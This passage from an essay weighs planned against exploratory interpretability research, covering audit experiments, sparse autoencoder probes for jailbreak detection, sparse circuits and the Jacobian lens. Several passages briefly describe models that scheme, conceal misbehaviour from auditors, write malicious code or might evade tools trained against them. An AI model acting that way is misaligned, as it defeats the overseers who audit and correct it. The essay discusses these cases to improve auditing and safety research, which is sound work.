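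An experiment could test whether auditors need white-box access or only the right to choose the tests. Researchers would give one group a set of models, some with planted flaws, and pay its members for every model that passes an audit. The group could select evidence but not invent it. One set of auditors would read the group's report, another could ask the group to run further tests, and a third would work directly on the weights. The researchers would then count how many flawed models each set of auditors passed and how many sound ones it rejected. If requesting tests worked as well as direct access, developers could keep their weights private. There appears to be no published version of this experiment.

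### Would officials decide differently?

Officials may also ignore good evidence or trust bad evidence. A test of this would give them realistic cases and ask whether they would allow a release, delay it or demand more tests. All of them would read the same behavioural report, but one group would also see relevant evidence from the model's internals, and another would see equally impressive technical diagrams that had no bearing on the question. If both additions changed decisions equally, officials would be responding to how scientific the material looked. A further group should see one more behavioural demonstration, which is Segerie's alternative.

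The researchers would have to know which models were dangerous to tell whether the internal evidence improved officials' decisions or only changed them. They should also include cases where that evidence is wrongly reassuring. If 40% of officials would delay a release after reading only the behavioural report, and 55% after also seeing the internal evidence, a reliable comparison would need about 170 people in each group. Few countries have that many officials working on frontier AI, so a study would probably have to recruit in several countries or give each person many cases.

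No experiment of this kind appears to have been published either. In the meantime, real decisions could provide some evidence, because the EU code requires developers to report how they decided to proceed with a model and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. Only summaries of these reports are published, but the AI Office receives the full versions and could check whether evidence from a model's internals has ever changed a release decision.

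## Whether interpretability research should be planned backward at all

Backchaining assumes that researchers can say in advance who will use a result and what it will change. Ngo thinks alignment researchers backchain too much. In a comment on Google DeepMind's pragmatic vision, he wrote that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs beforehand. Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had worked out the theory.

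Part of Ngo's concern is that researchers who must explain how their work will be useful within ten years tend to choose projects whose usefulness is easy to explain, and may never attempt the others. He also thinks much other safety work could turn out to be harmful or make no difference. Mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of what an intelligent agent is, are roughly the only two areas that seem robustly good to him.

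The history of Nanda's list supports Ngo. The list had nothing on monitoring deployed models, which Google DeepMind later counted among the main uses of a model's internals. A researcher who had planned backward from the list would have missed that use.

### Why unforeseeable uses are not enough

Nanda's fourteenth theory, that understanding must surely help somehow, is the most extreme form of Ngo's argument. But that argument would justify research on almost anything, and as Segerie objects, money and researchers are limited. The examples are also chosen from research that succeeded. People remember Newton's mechanics, but he also spent years on alchemy, which was just as open-ended.

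Ngo does offer a way to choose. He favours work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and whose success people could recognise before they had to rely on it. These criteria exclude a lot of research, but they don't determine how much to spend on the rest.

Experience may not settle whether exploratory or planned research is better, as an invented example shows. Suppose an exploratory project has a 1% chance of a breakthrough worth 500 units, and a planned project has a 50% chance of a result worth 6. Exploration is then worth 5 units on average and planning 3. If the chance of a breakthrough is instead 0.3%, exploration is worth only 1.5. A field that ran 100 exploratory projects would see no breakthrough 37% of the time if the chance were 1% and 74% of the time if it were 0.3%, so even 100 failures would be weak evidence about which chance was correct.

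Google DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to do it, though its members disagree about how much of the field should. They recommend more planning because they expect too many researchers to choose undirected work out of curiosity anyway.

Another reader replied to Ngo that curiosity had also produced the AI systems people now worry about. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that deep learning researchers put this aside to pursue scores that were easier to measure. He admitted that this kind of explanation is easy to construct after the fact.

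### Gao's case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao gives more specific reasons to seek understanding first. He compares partial methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, which yields little information per attempt and can give a misleading overall picture. A proper debugger shows the programmer several wrong assumptions at once. He expects the difference to matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they may when a model is scheming.

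His other reason is that future AI systems will probably be very different from today's. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when a new design will break it. One reader added that models trained against a tool might be less able to evade a deep explanation.

Like the pragmatists, Gao wants regular measurement, but he would measure how faithful an explanation is, regardless of whether it helps with a safety task.

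The results he cites are from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had few connections. They then wrote 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with a similar training loss.

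The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer detects the opening mark and records its type, and a later attention head copies the type to the end of the text. Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text.

This explanation implies the model should fail on a long nested list, because the extra text dilutes the average. The model did fail, and so did dense models of similar ability. A tester who knew only the model's outputs could have tried long lists, but would have had no particular reason to.

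The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day explaining each one by hand. They say the method cannot fully explain frontier models, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability. They would like to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that recur in larger systems.

They also propose training a sparse model to mirror a dense one on a narrow subject, such as deception. In a first trial, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark opened the text and translated this change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. If this worked for deception, a developer could use it in an audit without explaining the rest of the model.

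### How much understanding would be enough

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that mechanistic interpretability probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. He used the term for work that explains neurons and circuits and builds up from them. He thought methods that study the model at a higher level had a clearer route to usefulness, and that partial success with circuits was unlikely to be as useful.

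His standard was that researchers should be able to explain 90% of what training had achieved in almost any part of a model picked at random. For a whole model, this means that an AI rebuilt from the explanation would work as well as the original would have if trained with 90% of the compute.

That is harder than it sounds. Suppose a model's loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute. Training with 90% of the compute then raises the loss by only about 0.5%. An explanation that raises the loss by 10% is equivalent to a model trained with about 15% of the compute, since 1.1^(−20) ≈ 0.15. Greenblatt also estimated that an explanation of a trillion-parameter model would need at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages.

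In 2023 the field was very far from this. Explanations usually performed worse than much smaller models, even though researchers had chosen which parts to explain. He estimated that well-known work on curve detectors in an image model explained about half of the loss, but probably less than 10% of what training had achieved.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that the same was not true of the dense models, which are the kind that companies deploy. The sparse-model result comes closer to meeting Greenblatt's test than three hand-picked circuits do, although explaining many weights separately does not yet explain how they work together.

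The practical successes since 2023 also fit his view. Steering a model against evaluation awareness, for example, is a high-level method.

### What sparse autoencoders taught the field

Sparse autoencoders are the best-documented case of researchers improving a tool for a long time before testing whether it was useful. Researchers hoped that an autoencoder could turn any activation into a short list of concepts that people understand. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale these autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them.

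During much of 2024 the team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced activations with few active features. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reported a design that improved this trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. But nobody knew what a smaller error meant for practical use unless the error fell to zero, which seemed unrealistic. The team later said that in the first six months it had learnt little about whether its original hope was justified.

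It then chose a task that other people cared about: detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The researchers expected autoencoders to have an advantage because a probe that used only a few meaningful features should not rely on accidental patterns in its training data, and so should work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe.

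Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to the model Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. The test prompts included new jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

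The researchers also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. On familiar prompts, these probes scored less than 0.003 lower than probes trained on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, they scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after the extra training. The autoencoder had therefore lost information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

Other tests supported the same conclusion. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes on many datasets and found that those built on sparse autoencoders rarely performed best. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

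The autoencoder still helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their own data. One of its best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts simply responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. Correcting such flaws probably helped the linear probe too, so the final comparison somewhat understates what the autoencoder contributed. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws with simpler methods.

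Researchers using autoencoders also found, without having set out to, that models represent whether they recognise a person or thing. Steering with the features that represent this made a model invent facts about unknown names, or decline to answer easy questions about familiar ones.

Sam Marks, who worked on Anthropic's auditing game, questioned what the probing experiments had tested. He argued that even an autoencoder that found every concept perfectly might not produce better probes, because a classifier that relies on a few concepts will not necessarily work on new data. He thought some of the negative results should lower expectations of interpretability in general, since simpler methods had been enough. Members of the DeepMind team replied that they had also changed direction because of failures on other tasks and known defects in the autoencoders.

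Marks expects much of interpretability's value to come from cases where no data can separate a good reason for an answer from a bad one, such as when a model may give correct answers because they are true or because the user believes them. He and his colleagues had tried a simpler case, in which a classifier used gender to guess professions. They removed features related to gender without needing examples that separated gender from profession. Later work showed that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than they had thought, but a harder version would still be a fair test.

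People who favour planning can conclude that the team should have tried a practical task much earlier. It would then have learnt sooner that improving the reconstruction score did not improve the detector.

The episode counts more clearly against pursuing an intermediate score for its own sake than against open-ended research. In 2024 the team was optimising a score it had chosen in advance rather than exploring freely. The uses that survived were mostly discoveries, as defenders of exploration would expect.

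### How long to explore

Google DeepMind's two-week limit on curiosity-driven work can be a checkpoint rather than a deadline if there are signs of progress, and research on new architectures may need longer. The team also advises researchers to ask every few days what the main idea is, and preferably to talk to somebody outside the project at the end.

One project compared a model trained to reason with the earlier model it came from, and found that the two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and reconsidered. The earlier model could also reconsider, but was bad at judging when to do so. In a test they had not planned when the project began, the researchers let the earlier model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to reconsider. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance,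 which was good evidence for that explanation of the difference.

Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, works more loosely. His team starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries features, probes and steering until it understands what is happening. He finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but is wary of letting them guide the research.

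The work on evaluation awareness began this way, when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered a model towards thinking it was in real use. Another project in this style started from the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. After a month or two without a definite goal, the researchers found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent this character. This gave them their first practical question, which was whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to jailbreak. A strict two-week limit with one two-week extension might have ended the project too early.

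DeepMind's team thinks Lindsey can relax its rules because his small team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where discoveries are easier to make. Most researchers have less access. But nobody can tell from a few successes reported afterwards how many projects of this kind failed, for Lindsey's team or anyone else.

Funders could compare the two rules by randomly assigning similar projects to a two-week check or a three-month one. Two years later, reviewers who did not know which rule each project had followed would judge the results by what other people had done with them. Comparing the rules on rare breakthroughs would require far more projects than comparing them on ordinary successes.

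What researchers choose to study matters, as does the time limit. The DeepMind team recommends exploring behaviour in current models and holds work on toy models to a higher standard. Yet one of the team's examples of an unexpected discovery is a small model that learnt to represent an Othello board.

### Whether practical tests crowd out understanding

In 2026 a critic of the pragmatic approach argued that it combines the disadvantages of the alternatives. In this view, researchers spend time and compute studying a model's internals, but reviewers compare their results with those of black-box methods, which skip this work. Projects then survive because they improve a score, and nobody separately checks whether they explain anything.

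The critic's example is the natural language autoencoder, which can help an auditor without explaining how the model works. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which of the autoencoder's claims.

DeepMind's team has a partial answer, because the correct prediction about long lists would count as evidence of understanding under its rules. But the team also expects new methods to beat simpler ones. Gao and colleagues' sparse models would do badly by that standard today, since they require far more computation and no auditor can yet use them on a frontier model.

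The critic's warning is therefore reasonable for long-term work, but such work can still be tested. Researchers could use Gao's stricter measures of whether an explanation is faithful to decide which ambitious projects to continue, and developers could compare interpretability tools with black-box methods to decide which tools to adopt.

### Curiosity and the global workspace

A recent Anthropic project shows how a scientific question can lead to a possible use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) starts from a neuroscience theory that most of the brain's processing is unconscious, but a small part enters a shared "workspace", which lets people talk about it and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something with a similar function in language models, without claiming that the models have experiences.

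They built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which finds words that an activation makes the model more likely to say now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts and over tokens t and t′, with t′ ≥ t

where h is the activation at a given layer and token. The derivative measures how a small change at one point would affect the final layer at the same token or a later one. Averaging over 1,000 prompts removes effects that are peculiar to one context. The researchers then multiply an activation by J_ℓ and convert the result into scores for words.

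The representations the researchers found do more than prepare words for output. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a passage in Spanish. When the researchers replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French", the model answered that the passage was in French but still continued the text in Spanish. Anthropic reports that a model prevented from using the workspace these representations form still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning.

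The researchers then tried the lens on safety problems. In some tests it showed the words "fake" and "fictional", and removing the representations of those words could reveal misbehaviour that the model otherwise concealed. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

These results are promising, but steering vectors had already served the first purpose, and the malicious model had a known flaw. The lens would be a clear practical advance if auditors using it found more unknown flaws than auditors with the same time and simpler tools. Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open model, which makes the representations more credible but does not test whether the lens gives auditors that advantage.

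The work also suggested a new way to train models. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say could change how it reasons. A model trained to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect also behaved better when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement.

Somebody planning backward from safer training would probably not have reached this method without the discovery, so curiosity-driven research produced a possible use here. To find out whether developers should adopt the method, researchers would have to compare it with training the model directly on examples of good behaviour, using the same amount of data and compute.

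### When to plan and when to explore

Backchaining is the better guide when researchers can name the decision to be made, the rival method and a result that would favour one method over the other. They can usually do this once a tool exists and somebody has to decide whether to spend another year improving it. Sparse autoencoders were at that stage in 2024.

Exploration works better than planning backward when researchers cannot yet state the competing explanations, or when they would learn little about the real problem even by succeeding on every available task. It is a good choice when a model first shows some strange behaviour, particularly if a few weeks of work could produce a hypothesis. The researchers should set a date to review their progress and finish with a prediction that could prove wrong.

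Full reverse engineering takes years, so a two-week check can only test its individual steps. Funders who still want it to have a chance could reserve a fixed share of their money for it and judge the work by Gao's stricter tests. The share would depend on how likely they think a breakthrough is and how soon they expect dangerous systems.

When exploratory research produces a tool that someone wants to use in a release decision, the tool should be compared with simple methods, just as any other tool should. The Jacobian lens is now ready for that comparison.
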